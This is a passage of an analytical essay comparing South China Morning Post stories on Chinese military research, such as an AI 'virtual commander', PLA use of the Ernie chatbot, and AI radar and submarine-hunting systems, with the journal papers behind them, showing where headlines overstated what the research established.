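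The one-month delay proves little by itself, since Chen's ramjet story also came out a month after its paper. The choice of journal is better evidence, because a government that wanted to send foreigners a message would be unlikely to pick a provincial engineering journal that few Chinese specialists think highly of. The passages Pekingnology quotes from SCMP also cite only the paper, not an official announcement. The words "unveils" and "officially disclosed" were SCMP's own, so the Lowy scholar was in effect reading intent into the newspaper's wording.

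Nothing in the case rules out that Chinese officials know SCMP reads these journals and plant papers for it to find, which would rescue the theory. But the same is possible for any paper in CNKI, and without some sign of official involvement beyond routine clearance, it is only a guess. The clearance does suggest that whoever reviewed Hu's paper on an underwater grinder saw no harm in letting people read it.

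## How a journal paper becomes a news story

In June 2024, Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that engineers at the PLA's National Defence University had built a program that takes the top commander's place in simulated wars. He followed the usual order for such stories, opening with the system and why it might matter, then naming the journal, the month, the lead author and the institution, quoting the paper, and adding background on the United States. Caveats have no fixed place in such stories. The paper's abstract is free to read, so anyone can compare much of the story with its source.

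### Choosing a paper and writing the opening

SCMP tends to pick papers that are about a month old. According to Chen, the AI commander paper came out in May 2024. On 28 May, the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran *‘New form of war’* (2026), a copy of an SCMP story about AI in electronic warfare, which covers a paper dated 29 April. The copy has no byline, so the story may not be Chen's. Chen's *China not targeting US West Coast with ultra-large underwater drones* (2026) appeared 26 days after the paper that was probably its source. The ramjet and cable-cutter stories had similar delays. Someone at SCMP may well be going through each new batch of journal papers, but five stories are too few to be sure.

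Novelty seems to help a paper get picked. SCMP's headline calls the program the "world's first AI commander", and headlines in Chen's feed also claim world firsts for a microwave weapon and a floating island. One paper can't establish a world first in military research, because other countries keep much of theirs secret. The text of the story seems to have been more careful than its headline. Casawi's *WORLD’S FIRST AI MILITARY COMMANDER DEVELOPED AND CONFINED IN A CHINESE LAB*, a lightly reworded repost, refers to the highest-level role "publicly reported" for AI in military research.

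In the opening sentence, Chen writes that although China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, Chinese scientists have created an AI commander. Other openings are more dramatic. Chen begins *Chinese scientists work on powerful new ‘submarine killer’* with an imagined nuclear submarine whose sonar picks up a torpedo wandering in the distance. In the second sentence of a February 2026 story, Chen wrote that a microwave device "could become Starlink's worst nightmare".

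### The wrong journal

In the fourth paragraph of the AI commander story, Chen names his source as a peer-reviewed paper in the Chinese-language journal "Common Control & Simulation", by a team under the senior engineer Jia Chenxing. No journal of that name seems to exist. The paper is almost certainly *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025), which has the same lead author, the same college in Shijiazhuang and the same "virtual commander". Its catalogue record gives the journal as *Command Control and Simulation* (*Zhihui kongzhi yu fangzhen* in Chinese, where *zhihui* means "command"), so "Common" was a slip for "Command".

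The dates match less closely, since the paper is in the February 2025 issue, eight months after Chen's story. Chinese journals often release accepted papers online long before printing them, so this one probably first appeared in May 2024, but the record doesn't confirm it. The authors may also have revised the text before printing.

Other outlets copied the wrong journal name. Hawkins (2024) wrote in *Chinese scientists create the first AI military commander*, published by the technology site BGR on 18 June 2024, that the paper was "unfortunately" available only in a journal called Common Control & Simulation. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* gives the same name. Anyone who had looked for the paper would probably have noticed the mistake, so presumably neither writer opened it. SCMP got the name right in the 2026 story that The Star reprinted.

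### The commander in the story and in the abstract

The story and the abstract give the same purpose for the program. According to the story, the PLA tests its war plans, including plans for Taiwan and the South China Sea, in computer simulations. A simulation of a whole campaign needs a senior commander to respond to unexpected events, but few of the PLA's senior commanders have time to spare. In the abstract, Jia and colleagues likewise write that existing simulations have no commander able to make intelligent decisions, which makes them hard to run without people.

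Chen's phrase "unprecedented supreme command authority" is accurate in a narrow sense, because the program plays the highest-ranking officer and commands the simulated forces, but it has no authority outside the simulation.

The two accounts are also consistent about how the program imitates a person. According to Casawi, Jia's team started with the character of a calm, experienced strategist who recalls similar situations and quickly forms a workable plan. Users can adjust this personality. The team also limited how much knowledge the program can store, so it discards some items when the store is full, much as people forget.

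Jia and colleagues write that they based their design on "natural decision-making", which English-speaking psychologists usually call naturalistic decision-making. The theory grew out of studies of people such as fire officers. Under pressure, they usually recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before and take the first plan that seems likely to work, rather than comparing options. A program built this way seems closer to older AI systems that look up stored cases than to a large language model like ChatGPT, which Hawkins mentions in the BGR story.

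Chen's article and the paper's abstract differ on testing. Chen describes the program as "learning and growing fast in the endlessly evolving virtual wars". In the abstract, the authors define the virtual commander's role, construct a framework, and design models of its thinking and behaviour. They don't mention a war game it took part in, an opponent or a score. The full paper may include a trial run, but engineers with good results usually put them in the abstract. The paper looks like a proposal for a system, perhaps with some demonstration, but Chen's readers would have thought the system was already operating.

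Later versions made the program sound even more capable. Hawkins changed "growing fast" to learning "at an exponential rate". Casawi wrote that the program identifies new threats and makes plans, which could just describe what it is designed to do, but EurAsian Times wrote that it "has been able to" do these things.

The paper's claim to offer a solution changed in the news coverage. In the abstract, Jia and colleagues call their model a "feasible solution" to a technical bottleneck, the difficulty of running simulations with no people involved. Chen writes that the team saw both potential and risk in military AI, and that the project offered a "viable" solution to this "growing conundrum". The team may have discussed those risks elsewhere in the paper, but in the abstract the solution is to the simulation problem. Hawkins later wrote that the reports showed that using AI in the military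 was itself "a very 'viable' solution".

### Background and caveats

Chen adds much context that he does not attribute to the paper, most prominently the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA. The slogan goes back to Mao and concerns the Party's control over its generals. Chen presents it as the reason an AI may not command troops. This is a sensible reading, but he cites no rule about AI.

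The claim that the PLA wants people in charge has better support. In August 2026 War on the Rocks, an American site on defence and strategy, wrote that the PLA's official newspaper repeats this point whenever it discusses AI and command. According to the newspaper, machines may sort data and draft options, but a human commander keeps the final authority and the responsibility.

The claim that the program is kept in a laboratory "cage" is harder to support. Chen writes that it is "strictly confined" to the college, and SCMP's headline makes this sound like a precaution against a dangerous machine. The paper's abstract describes the program as a component of simulation software. It would have nothing to command outside the simulation, so confining it takes no special effort.

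Later reports can present this kind of context as a finding. EurAsian Times attributes the Party principle to the paper. It also says the program has "various avatars" that mimic the styles of generals such as Peng Dehuai, who fought American forces in Korea. In Casawi's version, the generals only illustrate how much commanders differ, and there is no sign that Jia's team modelled any of them.

The comparison with the United States came from the paper, if Chen's attribution is right. He cites Jia's team as saying that the US Army uses AI only as a commander's "virtual staff". Chinese engineers often begin a paper by reviewing foreign work, which gives reporters material on American forces.

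Material on current wars is more likely to be the reporter's own, and it can come before the research. Chen's September 2025 story about a laboratory experiment on nuclear strikes opened with the American bombing of Iran that June. In the electronic warfare story, SCMP says Iranian air defences exploited weaknesses in American systems, then asks how those systems would fare against China's, a question The Star's copy does not attribute to the researchers. The results follow, including a fall in error rates under jamming from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

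Chen sometimes puts caveats near the top of a story, although critics of science reporting often complain that they come at the end. The AI commander story mentions the laboratory in its headline, and the summary under the submarine-killer headline attributes the results to computer simulations. In September 2025, under a headline about China fielding a prototype of a global missile-defence system, Chen noted in the second sentence that it was "still in its early stages of development". Readers who see only the headline will miss that caveat. The AI commander story needed a different caveat, about whether the team had reported any test results.

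### Papers and interviews

Most of the quotations in these stories come from papers, though the wording doesn't always make that clear. "Wrote Jia and his colleagues" points to a paper, but "said Jia's team" and "they added", which also appear in Casawi's version, could refer to a conversation. In *Chinese, US scientists develop AI technology to help detect submarines*, Chen reports what the researchers "say" their system will do, which could come from either.

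Chen attributed the drone refuelling test to "scientists involved in the project". The phrase suggests a source inside the programme, but Chen can also use such wording for people quoted from a published paper. In a November 2025 story about a gold deposit, Chen credited "government geologists involved in the survey", then two paragraphs later quoted one of them from a paper published on 4 November.

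SCMP sometimes interviews the people who do the work. Defense One's *China's Robot Subs Will Lean Heavily on AI* (2018) describes a rare interview with Lin Yang, who ran the 912 Project, a classified programme to develop military underwater robots by 2021. Lin told SCMP that the robots would supplement the navy's crewed submarines. Chen may not have been the interviewer. An interview can produce information that isn't in any journal, but it also lets an official choose what to reveal. Defense One treated this one as a possible clue to Beijing's "messaging and deterrence strategies".

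Neither the AI commander story nor the electronic warfare story quotes an outside scientist, named or unnamed, or reports that an author declined to comment. Such lines usually come late in an article, and Chen's feed shows only short openings, so it can't be used to judge how common they are in his other stories. An outside specialist could have told readers whether Jia's team had a working system or a design. Chen may have asked the researchers for comment without reporting it, and a PLA employee would probably need permission to answer.

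### The "lead scientist" and the underwater drones

The April 2026 story on underwater drones shows how hard it can be to tell a paper from an interview. SCMP's headline attributes to a "lead scientist" the statement that China is not targeting the American West Coast. The likeliest candidate is Yan Zheping, a professor at Harbin Engineering University and first author of a survey released online on 10 March, by Yan, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Review of multidisciplinary design optimization and development for large-scale UUVs*. (UUVs are unmanned underwater vehicles.)

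Yan and colleagues compare what different countries want from these vehicles. The United States wants them for a full range of missions, Russia for strategic deterrence, and China mainly for near-sea defence and reconnaissance, along with civilian research. The headline is probably based on this comparison, although the comparison doesn't mention the West Coast. For the Chinese part, the authors cite a 2023 article by other researchers on unmanned systems at sea.

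So the story is most likely based on a literature review, and "lead scientist" most likely means the review's lead author. Yan may also have spoken to Chen, but nothing in the opening lines suggests an interview. If the review is the source, its authors made only a general remark about where Chinese work is concentrated, and the headline turned it into an assurance about targets.

Two details in the opening also differ from the review. Chen names the drones in the 2025 parade as HSU001 and AJX002. According to Yan and colleagues, HSU001 is a medium-sized vehicle from the 2019 parade, and the new drone in 2025 was HSU100. In the opening lines reproduced in OODA Loop's *China not targeting US West Coast with ultra-large underwater drones*, Chen writes that the new class of Chinese drones dwarfs the "15-metre" American Orca. Yan and colleagues put the Orca at about 26 metres with its payload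 section attached. The Chinese drone of more than 40 metres that Chen also mentions would be longer than the Orca at either length, but the two parade models, at just under 20 metres, would be shorter than a 26-metre Orca.

### What a reader can trace

Chen's story brought Jia's work to English-speaking readers. He gave the wrong journal name, but he correctly reported the lead author, the college and the term "virtual commander", which was enough for a specialist to find the paper.

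But SCMP's story doesn't link to the paper, and it gives neither the paper's title nor the author's name in Chinese characters, so readers have to search for the paper themselves. Many Chinese characters share a spelling in the Latin alphabet, so "Jia Chenxing" could be any of several people.

Paywalls don't explain every missing link. Yan's review is free on the journal's website and has a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to it. Jia's paper is also free now, though that copy dates from the printed issue and may not have been available in June 2024. Even if it wasn't, SCMP could have printed the Chinese title. The writers at BGR and EurAsian Times, who named a journal that doesn't exist, could then have looked the paper up more easily.

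## What happened when stories were checked against their papers

On Friday 12 January 2024, five months before the AI commander story, SCMP published *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*. It reported that PLA researchers were using Ernie and Spark, two Chinese chatbots similar to ChatGPT, to teach a military AI about human enemies. Shares in Baidu, which makes Ernie, fell 11.5% in Hong Kong on the next trading day. That night Pekingnology compared the story, paragraph by paragraph, with its source.

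The story's byline is unconfirmed, so Chen may not have written it, and the case is evidence about SCMP's science reporting rather than about him. The story does resemble Chen's reports in form, though, and its source was a December 2023 paper in *Command Control & Simulation*, which also published the AI commander paper.

### The Baidu story and the paper

In the first version of its story, SCMP said that a laboratory of the PLA's Strategic Support Force, which then handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, had "forged a physical link" between its AI system and the two chatbots. The military AI turned sensor data and front-line reports into text or images, passed them to the chatbots, then wrote its own follow-up prompts. SCMP called the process "completely free of human involvement". It also said the chatbots had "successfully predicted the next move of the US military" in a simulation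 of a 2011 American invasion of Libya.

Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University wrote the paper. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* prints long passages of it in Chinese next to English translations, so people who read Chinese can check both Pekingnology's account and the SCMP's against the original text.

In those passages Sun and colleagues propose a design for a "situation awareness agent", a program that would take in the state of a battlefield and forecast how it might develop. It would have components for memory, planning, execution and evaluation. A large language model would serve as the long-term memory, because prompts can retrieve the general knowledge the model learned in training. In their conclusion they call the proposal "a preliminary idea and attempt".

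The researchers tested a drastically simplified version of the idea. They used a public chatbot in place of the memory, and used each answer as the starting point for the next question instead of building a planning component. The trial consisted of three prompts, two for Ernie and one for Spark.

The first prompt gave Ernie a list of Libyan and American forces and some targets in Tripoli, and asked for an American plan of attack, in particular the route of the reconnaissance flights in the first phase. Ernie assigned half the aircraft to one task and half to another, and noted that each F-111F bomber carries two people. The published part of its answer contains no route. The second prompt asked how Libya should respond if it learned of the plan. Ernie suggested moving air-defence missiles to cities such as Tripoli and Benghazi, attacking the American carriers with anti-ship missiles, jamming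 American aircraft, and working with countries such as Russia.

The team used a map of the 1991 Gulf War with Spark, asking it to predict the next moves of six formations on the American side. Sun and colleagues had found Ernie's answers too general to be of much use. They thought the map made the predictions more specific, and it did, but Spark predicted that four of the six formations would move towards Hafar al-Batin, which is in Saudi Arabia, on the coalition's own side of the border. Pekingnology overlooked this. SCMP reported that the map had "significantly improved the performance" of the chatbots and that the resulting predictions "met practical application requirements".

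### Where the two accounts differ

The main error in SCMP's story is that it treats the military AI as a working system. Sun's team had a design for one, but nothing in the translated passages suggests that they had built it. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves. SCMP also reported that the military AI had drawn Spark's "detailed military map", but the researchers say they took it from a "classic" battle, and Pekingnology found matching maps online with the same parachute symbols.

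Sun and colleagues deserve some of the blame, because a reporter working quickly could easily misread their wording. They call their three prompts "experiments" and write that the agent "uses natural language to describe the battlefield situation", as though the agent already existed. They make clear only in the next paragraph that the description was part of a prompt they had put together.

The claim about human involvement seems to come from a sentence containing *quan zidong*, which ordinarily means "fully automatic". Pekingnology calls SCMP's version a mistranslation and prefers "of its own volition", but SCMP was closer to the Chinese. SCMP's mistake was to read the sentence as a description of what happened when Sun and colleagues put questions to Ernie. They were defining the kind of forecasting they hope to achieve, in which a machine works out the result of a battle by itself.

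SCMP also got the Libyan scenario wrong by 25 years. The first prompt lists 24 F-111F bombers, and Ernie's answer mentions the carriers America and Coral Sea. The US Air Force retired the F-111F in 1996, and the Coral Sea left service in 1990. The scenario is clearly the American air raid of April 1986. (Pekingnology has the right year but calls it Operation Prairie Fire, which was a naval action in the Gulf of Sidra a few weeks earlier.)

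The correct date also makes the "successful" prediction less impressive. Yuxuan Jia of Pekingnology points out that Ernie's training data could have included accounts of such a famous raid. The researchers had also supplied the outline of the answer in their prompt, which told Ernie to assume that the Americans would destroy the air defences first and then strike the main targets.

According to SCMP, Sun "acknowledged in the paper" that the published work was "only the tip of the iceberg" of an ambitious project. Pekingnology couldn't find the expression, or anything like it, in the paper. SCMP didn't put the words in quotation marks, so they may be a loose paraphrase of the authors' remarks about further research. If so, it was a bad paraphrase, because readers would take "preliminary" to mean that there isn't much yet and "tip of the iceberg" to mean that the PLA is hiding the rest.

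SCMP did include some caveats. It reported that the work was preliminary and for research purposes, and that Ernie's forecasts were sometimes vague. It quoted an unnamed computer scientist in Beijing, who warned against giving chatbots unrestricted access to military networks but didn't assess the paper. It also noted that the paper didn't explain how the military AI and the chatbots were connected. That omission should have been a warning to the newspaper as well as its readers, since the simplest explanation was that there was no link.

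### The fall in Baidu's shares and the correction

Baidu told SCMP on Saturday 13 January that it had no partnership with the university and no knowledge of the project. The company said that if the researchers had used its model, they would have used the public version. Its American shares had fallen 7% the day before, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu's ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army*. On Monday its Hong Kong shares closed at HK$100.50, and Pekingnology put the day's loss at HK$36 billion.

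AP's *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked* attributed the fall to investors' fear that the United States would impose sanctions on Baidu, as it had on the telecommunications company Huawei. That fear made the phrase "physical link" especially damaging, because a dedicated connection would suggest that Baidu had agreed to help the PLA, whereas anyone can type a question into a public chatbot.

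On Monday evening Baidu said in a stock exchange announcement, *Response to Media Reports* (2024), that the authors had used functions available to any user and that Baidu had provided no "tailored service" to them or their institutions. Baidu had an obvious interest in saying so, and it described the authors only as scholars at "a Chinese university", without saying whose university it was. But its account of the paper agrees with Pekingnology's translation, as does TechNode's *Baidu denies report of partnership with Chinese military organizations* (2024), which describes Ernie as an example the authors used.

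SCMP had by then changed its text to say that the laboratory "tested its AI system on" the two chatbots, and had added a note explaining the change. Pekingnology's original critique dates the note to 6:04 pm on Monday, but its 2025 review places the correction on Tuesday afternoon, after the critique. Monday must be right, because Baidu's announcement, dated Monday 15 January, mentions the correction. So does Goldstein (2024), *Baidu denies Chinese military link after report sent stock tumbling*, a MarketWatch item with a time stamp equivalent to 8:32 pm that day in Hong Kong. Pekingnology's critique therefore can't have prompted the correction, although a reader of the 2025 review might assume it did.

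The correction was also narrow. The amended story's headline still says the military AI connects to commercial models, and the story still describes the process as free of human involvement. A line under the headline now gives Baidu's position that there is "no direct link", but the text still refers to "the link between the two systems".

The shares rebounded by as much as 4.3% on Tuesday before losing part of the gain, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu Recoups Some Losses After Denying Report on PLA AI Links* (2024). Analysts at Citigroup thought investors might have overreacted because the market was already gloomy. On Wednesday the price fell to HK$96.80, below Monday's close, according to Verdict's *US "will probably sanction" Baidu despite Chinese military AI denials*. The wider market was also falling, so it would be wrong to blame SCMP for the whole decline.

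Verdict also reported that a link to Sun's paper led to an error page in Hong Kong and Taiwan but still worked in mainland China. That would have made the story harder to check from abroad that week.

### Later uses of the story

In the Chinese state-run Global Times article *Baidu strongly denies rumor of link between its AI tool* (2024), experts criticised "Western media" for relying on sources without authority, although the story came from Hong Kong.

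Researchers kept using the story, mostly second-hand. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) cites a version from the website Interesting Engineering. So does *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), whose reference list describes China as building "an AI army general". The Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA was still repeating the claim in late 2025 or later. Its *Generative AI and Military Applications* reports that Sun's team is developing a model to predict the behaviour of "enemy humans", and cites an Interesting Engineering article that it dates to 14 January 2024, the day before SCMP's correction. However, it lists the project under "futuristic" applications.

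Later evidence supports SCMP on the broader subject but counts against a direct connection. In *Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 assessment, the security company Recorded Future judged that the PLA and the defence industry had "very likely" adapted foreign and domestic language models for intelligence work. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, which carries Reuters reporting, describes a paper by researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit who wrote that they couldn't use commercial models directly on classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks.

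### The Nvidia module

Pekingnology's 2025 review covers nine stories from April 2024 to March 2025. Two are about AI, and SCMP published them three days apart in April 2024. The review names no reporters, but SCMP's page lists Stephen Chen as the author of one, and an Italian news site, Blitz Quotidiano, credits him with the other.

In *Tech war*, Chen wrote that Chinese researchers had installed an Nvidia Jetson TX2i, a small computer module that anyone can buy online, "into an air-breathing hypersonic aircraft" able to fly at more than seven times the speed of sound. His source was a paper by engineers at Dalian University of Technology and the Beijing Power Machinery Institute, the engine developer that produced the 2026 ramjet paper.

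The paper is about running a mathematical model of a scramjet engine quickly. In a scramjet, fuel burns in air moving faster than sound, so the controller has very little time to react. The controller could do better if it ran a model of the engine during flight, but such models need a lot of computing. The engineers used a one-dimensional model, which follows the airflow along the length of the engine and ignores differences across it. They split the calculation between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor on an embedded controller, a compact computer built into a machine. They report in the abstract that this made the calculation more than 6.7 times faster, with every run finishing within 25 milliseconds.

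The paper's abstract doesn't mention any aircraft. Near the end, in Pekingnology's translation, the paper says that it modelled only the combustion chamber, and that use in a hypersonic vehicle would need further work on the air intake and shock waves. Chen quoted only the second point, about further work, and by Pekingnology's count it didn't appear until the 17th paragraph. The full text of SCMP's *Tech war* therefore contradicts its opening.

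One of Chen's numbers also looks doubtful. He wrote that calculations that used to take "seconds" now took 25 milliseconds. A 6.7-fold speed-up would imply that they used to take about 170 milliseconds. The paper may include a slower comparison, since 6.7 is the minimum speed-up claimed, but the abstract doesn't support "seconds".

Pekingnology goes too far the other way when it dismisses the work as "some mathematical optimizations". The engineers tested their model on the type of hardware an engine controller would use, and one of the two institutions builds missile engines. Chen also did some of the checking that critics find missing from these stories. He reported that Nvidia had no comment, that the authors could not be reached, and that nobody knew why they had picked an American chip.

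Defence publications repeated the stronger version. Shephard Media reported in *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon performance* that the researchers had used the chip to improve the scramjet "on a hypersonic weapon".

### The "smart" water cannon

In *Subdue the enemy without fighting*, Chen described the world's first "smart" water cannon, controlled by AI, and connected it with clashes between Chinese and Philippine ships in the South China Sea. The paper, by Cheng Bosen and colleagues at a marine propulsion institute in Wuhan, deals with the narrower problem of a ship's roll making the jet miss. Motion sensors measure the roll and a statistical model compensates for it, while a camera records where the water lands and a second algorithm corrects the aim. According to the abstract, the combination cut the error by more than 33%.

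Chen reported a two-metre error "under rough sea conditions with four-metre waves". Pekingnology, going by a photograph in the paper, says the team fixed the cannon to the ground beside what looks like a small river. If so, any four-metre waves were simulated, perhaps by a platform that moved the cannon as a ship would, though readers of the story would have pictured a coastguard vessel in a storm.

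Pekingnology's other complaints are less convincing. It doubts that a camera and an algorithm amount to AI, but the abstract mentions back-propagation, the standard method of training neural networks, so Chen's label is defensible, if generous. It also objects that SCMP took "subdue the enemy without fighting" from an "entirely unrelated" paper, but Chen attributes the phrase to researchers at a maritime police academy who were writing about non-lethal weapons at sea, including water cannons. The fault is in the headline, which appears to apply the phrase to Cheng's device. EurAsian Times then wrote that with the new cannon Beijing "appears poised to further bolster its maritime claims".

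### How much the review can show

Some of the other seven stories have similar problems, though their bylines are unconfirmed. In one, SCMP reported that a Chinese method had increased the F-22 fighter's radar signature 60,000 times. Pekingnology found neither the F-22 nor the number in the paper, which reports computer simulations of how to allocate radar power. SCMP probably calculated the number itself. Its story put the F-22's signature at one square centimetre and said the method made such an aircraft look like one with a signature of six square metres, which is 60,000 times as large.

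Nine stories chosen by a critic can't provide an error rate. Pekingnology's author was looking for exaggeration and, unsurprisingly, nearly all the errors make the research sound more advanced or more military than it was. A fair estimate would need a random sample of SCMP's stories from journal papers, checked by specialists in each subject. Pekingnology's author admits to learning about radar to write the review, and asks specialists to send corrections.

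SCMP's corrections partly answer the criticism. Besides the Baidu note, Pekingnology records a correction to an August 2024 story about underwater communication, which had credited Huawei with the technology in its headline and first sentence. SCMP rewrote both and explained that the coding method was widely used and not exclusive to Huawei. Both corrections concern a large company's connection to military research. Huawei and Baidu had good reason to care about such a claim, while an engineer whose water cannon was overstated has much less reason to write to the editor.

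## What a paper can show about weapons in service

Journal papers are good evidence about the early stages of weapons development but poor evidence about the late ones. A weapon usually starts as a proposal, then goes through computer simulation, laboratory tests of real parts (bench tests) and trials in the field or in flight. If the results are good enough, the military may order it, but it is a deployed capability only once units receive it. Chen skipped several of these stages in the Nvidia story when he reported that engineers had installed a chip in a hypersonic aircraft. They had only used the chip to run a model of an engine.

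| Stage | Evidence that a system has reached it | What a journal paper can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A published design or a patent application | That the authors had the idea, and how it should work |
| Simulation | Results from a computer model, with its settings | How the design performs under the authors' assumptions |
| Bench test | Measurements from real hardware in a laboratory | That some part of the system works in controlled conditions |
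| Field or flight test | Trial data, photographs, satellite images | That a prototype worked on the occasions the authors describe |
| Procurement | A tender, then a contract award | Very little, since authors seldom discuss orders |
| Delivery to units | Serial numbers, unit markings, reports of exercises | Almost nothing, unless the authors serve in the unit |

Software follows this order less strictly, because an army can buy or download a finished commercial model without any of its own researchers writing a paper first. The Chinese company DeepSeek released two prominent language models in December 2024 and January 2025. By February, according to Recorded Future, its name appeared in the procurement documents of the PLA and the defence industry.

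Even a test with real hardware can cover only a narrow set of conditions. In January 2026 Chen reported that a military drone carrying an infantry rifle had hit a human-sized target with all 20 of its shots. The drone fired single rounds while hovering 100 metres from a board 50 cm square. A drone that hits 90% of the time would hit 20 in a row about once in eight attempts, so the "100% hit rate" in the headline is less certain than it sounds. The headline also calls it a "Chinese army" drone, which many readers will take to mean the army has it.

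### The submarine figure

Chen's *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*, published on 14 September 2025, is about a system at the simulation stage. It reports on an August paper by a team led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. The system takes data from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar, along with the water's temperature and salt content, which affect how sound travels. It builds a live picture of the sea and uses it to choose where to search, instead of following a fixed pattern.

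The 5% figure comes from simulations, as Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* reports. Chen doesn't mention simulation in his first six paragraphs, where he writes that the research "unveiled" a system "capable of hunting even the quietest submarines". Most readers would conclude that the system exists.

A figure like this depends on the settings the engineers choose for the simulation, such as how much noise the submarine makes, how far away a buoy can detect it, how many buoys the helicopters carry and what the submarine does when it detects them coming. The size of the search area matters as much as any of these. A 95% success rate may be easy to get if the helicopters start with a good idea of where the submarine is, but it would be astonishing over an empty stretch of the Pacific.

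The noise setting is a particular problem because navies guard that information closely. The PLA may have recordings of American submarines, but secrecy review should keep them out of a published paper, so Meng's team presumably used public estimates or made-up values. Western researchers have the same trouble with Chinese equipment. Kirchberger (2023) told a US congressional commission that classified evidence on how Chinese submarines and anti-submarine systems perform was inaccessible, and that the resulting gap in knowledge was probably "considerable".

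It is also unclear whether the 5% is the share of submarines that would escape detection or the share that would survive. Chen writes that one submarine in 20 would escape "detection and attack". The German broadcaster DW describes a system that can reportedly detect 95% of submarines, which is a weaker claim, because a crew that finds a submarine still has to hit it. If the system found 95% of them and torpedoes sank 60% of those, 43% would survive. The summary under SCMP's headline reverses the figure by saying the technology could "prevent one in 20 from escaping attack", which would mean that 19 in 20 escape.

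A comparison with an ordinary search pattern in the same simulated sea would be more useful than the 5%. If Meng's method found the submarine more often, the PLA would have a reason to develop it further. Many of the doubtful settings would affect both methods, so they would matter less.

The general aim is credible. In 2018 SCMP reported on plans for AI to help Chinese submarine commanders. Defense One's *Chinese Sub Commanders May Get AI Help for Decision-Making* (2018) judged that AI could plausibly soon process sonar signals and recognise underwater targets, and perhaps give commanders more direct help later. DW's suggestion that the 2025 study might be psychological warfare is less convincing, for the same reasons that weaken the signalling theory about the cable cutter.

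### The radar test

The radar in Chen's *AI-powered radar cannot be jammed, China’s landmark test flight result suggests* was further along in development. Zhang Jie's team works at the 14th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) in Nanjing. Chen calls the institute the country's premier centre for radar development. In a paper in the journal *Informatisation Research*, Zhang wrote that "tracking continuity" under jamming had risen from 70–80% to over 99%. In other words, the radar used to lose its target 20–30% of the time under jamming and now loses it less than 1% of the time.

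Jammers hide a radar's echoes in noise or send back false ones. According to Electronics360's *New Chinese radar tech alters signals to evade tracking* (2025), a new Chinese radar system continuously analyses the radio spectrum for interference and can then change its frequency, the shape of its signal and the direction of its beam.

A flight test is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because vibration, stray echoes from the ground and overheating parts affect a real radar even if nobody thought to model them. Zhang's team had a radar that fitted into an aircraft, and its software reacted fast enough to keep tracking a target.

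Chen's story doesn't identify the aircraft, which matters because researchers often test radars on whatever plane is cheap and has room for the equipment. Chen's *World first* describes tests of a different radar on two Cessna-208 Caravans, which are light propeller planes. A radar that works in a Caravan may still be too big for a fighter's nose or need more power than the fighter can supply. In *China Trials Adaptive AI Radar Capable of Resisting Jamming in Flight*, the Israeli site iHLS added that the test took place "aboard a military aircraft", although Chen had written only that the radar was meant for one.

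The choice of jammer probably matters even more. Zhang's team or its partners presumably supplied it. If they also trained the AI on the same kinds of jamming, the 99% is a poor guide to how well the radar would work against an unfamiliar American jammer. A pilot would also want to know how many flights the team made, how far away the target was and how old the "conventional" radar was.

SCMP's headline, "cannot be jammed", goes well beyond any of this. Chen also writes that AI raised the "detection rate", but the sentence he quotes from Zhang is about tracking, which means following a target the radar has already found. Zhang's forecast was more cautious. He wrote that a "paradigm shift" in radar design was "on the horizon", which doesn't fit well with a technology already in service.

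### Work that nobody builds and work that nobody publishes

Many designs in journals go no further, but there is no good figure for how many. In a 2022 survey by China's patent office, universities reported that they had industrialised 3.9% of their invention patents, meaning roughly that the patents had led to products. At most, this shows that Chinese universities produce a lot of inventions that nobody goes on to use. It doesn't show that 96% of the research in Chen's stories comes to nothing. The survey covered patents rather than papers, and a professor may file a patent mainly to help with a promotion. Companies reported a much higher rate in the same survey, and defence institutes like Meng's and Zhang's also differ from universities because building equipment is a large part of their job.

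Because of secrecy, papers can also understate what the PLA has. In CSET's study of Chinese military AI, Sam Bresnick warns that even authors in the PLA may not know about its latest advances, or may not have permission to discuss them. Some of the PLA's hardware becomes known in other ways. The defence publisher Janes measured a Chinese drone's wingspan at 52–53 metres, using satellite images of an air base in Xinjiang taken in May 2025. Pictures of the drone in flight appeared on the Chinese social network Weibo in September 2026. Janes still uses a provisional name for it, WZ-X, and cannot confirm whether it carries weapons.

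Readers who rely on stories from journal papers may overrate the systems in those papers and also miss the most important things the PLA is building. These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different weapons.

### Reading many papers at once

A larger set of papers can show what problems Chinese researchers see in military AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 whose authors discussed obstacles. Twenty of those came from people at the PLA or its academies and 16 from the defence industry. Many of the authors thought China was behind the United States and worried about the PLA's data, sensors and standards for testing and evaluation.

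Criticising the PLA in print can damage a career, which makes these complaints more believable. The complaint about testing is also relevant to the radar story, since a result like Zhang's is only as reliable as the test that produced it. But Bresnick says it is unclear how far the authors' perceptions match reality. Nearly all the articles also predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what units use now.

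The New York Times review of over 100 studies is more recent but also deals mainly with what researchers think, in this case their fears for China's nuclear missiles. Its reporter, Chris Buckley, also spoke to experts and former US officials. According to Stanciuc, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut its decision-making time from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This Chinese estimate is good evidence of worry in Beijing, but it doesn't show whether American forces have such a system or what Chinese missile units use.

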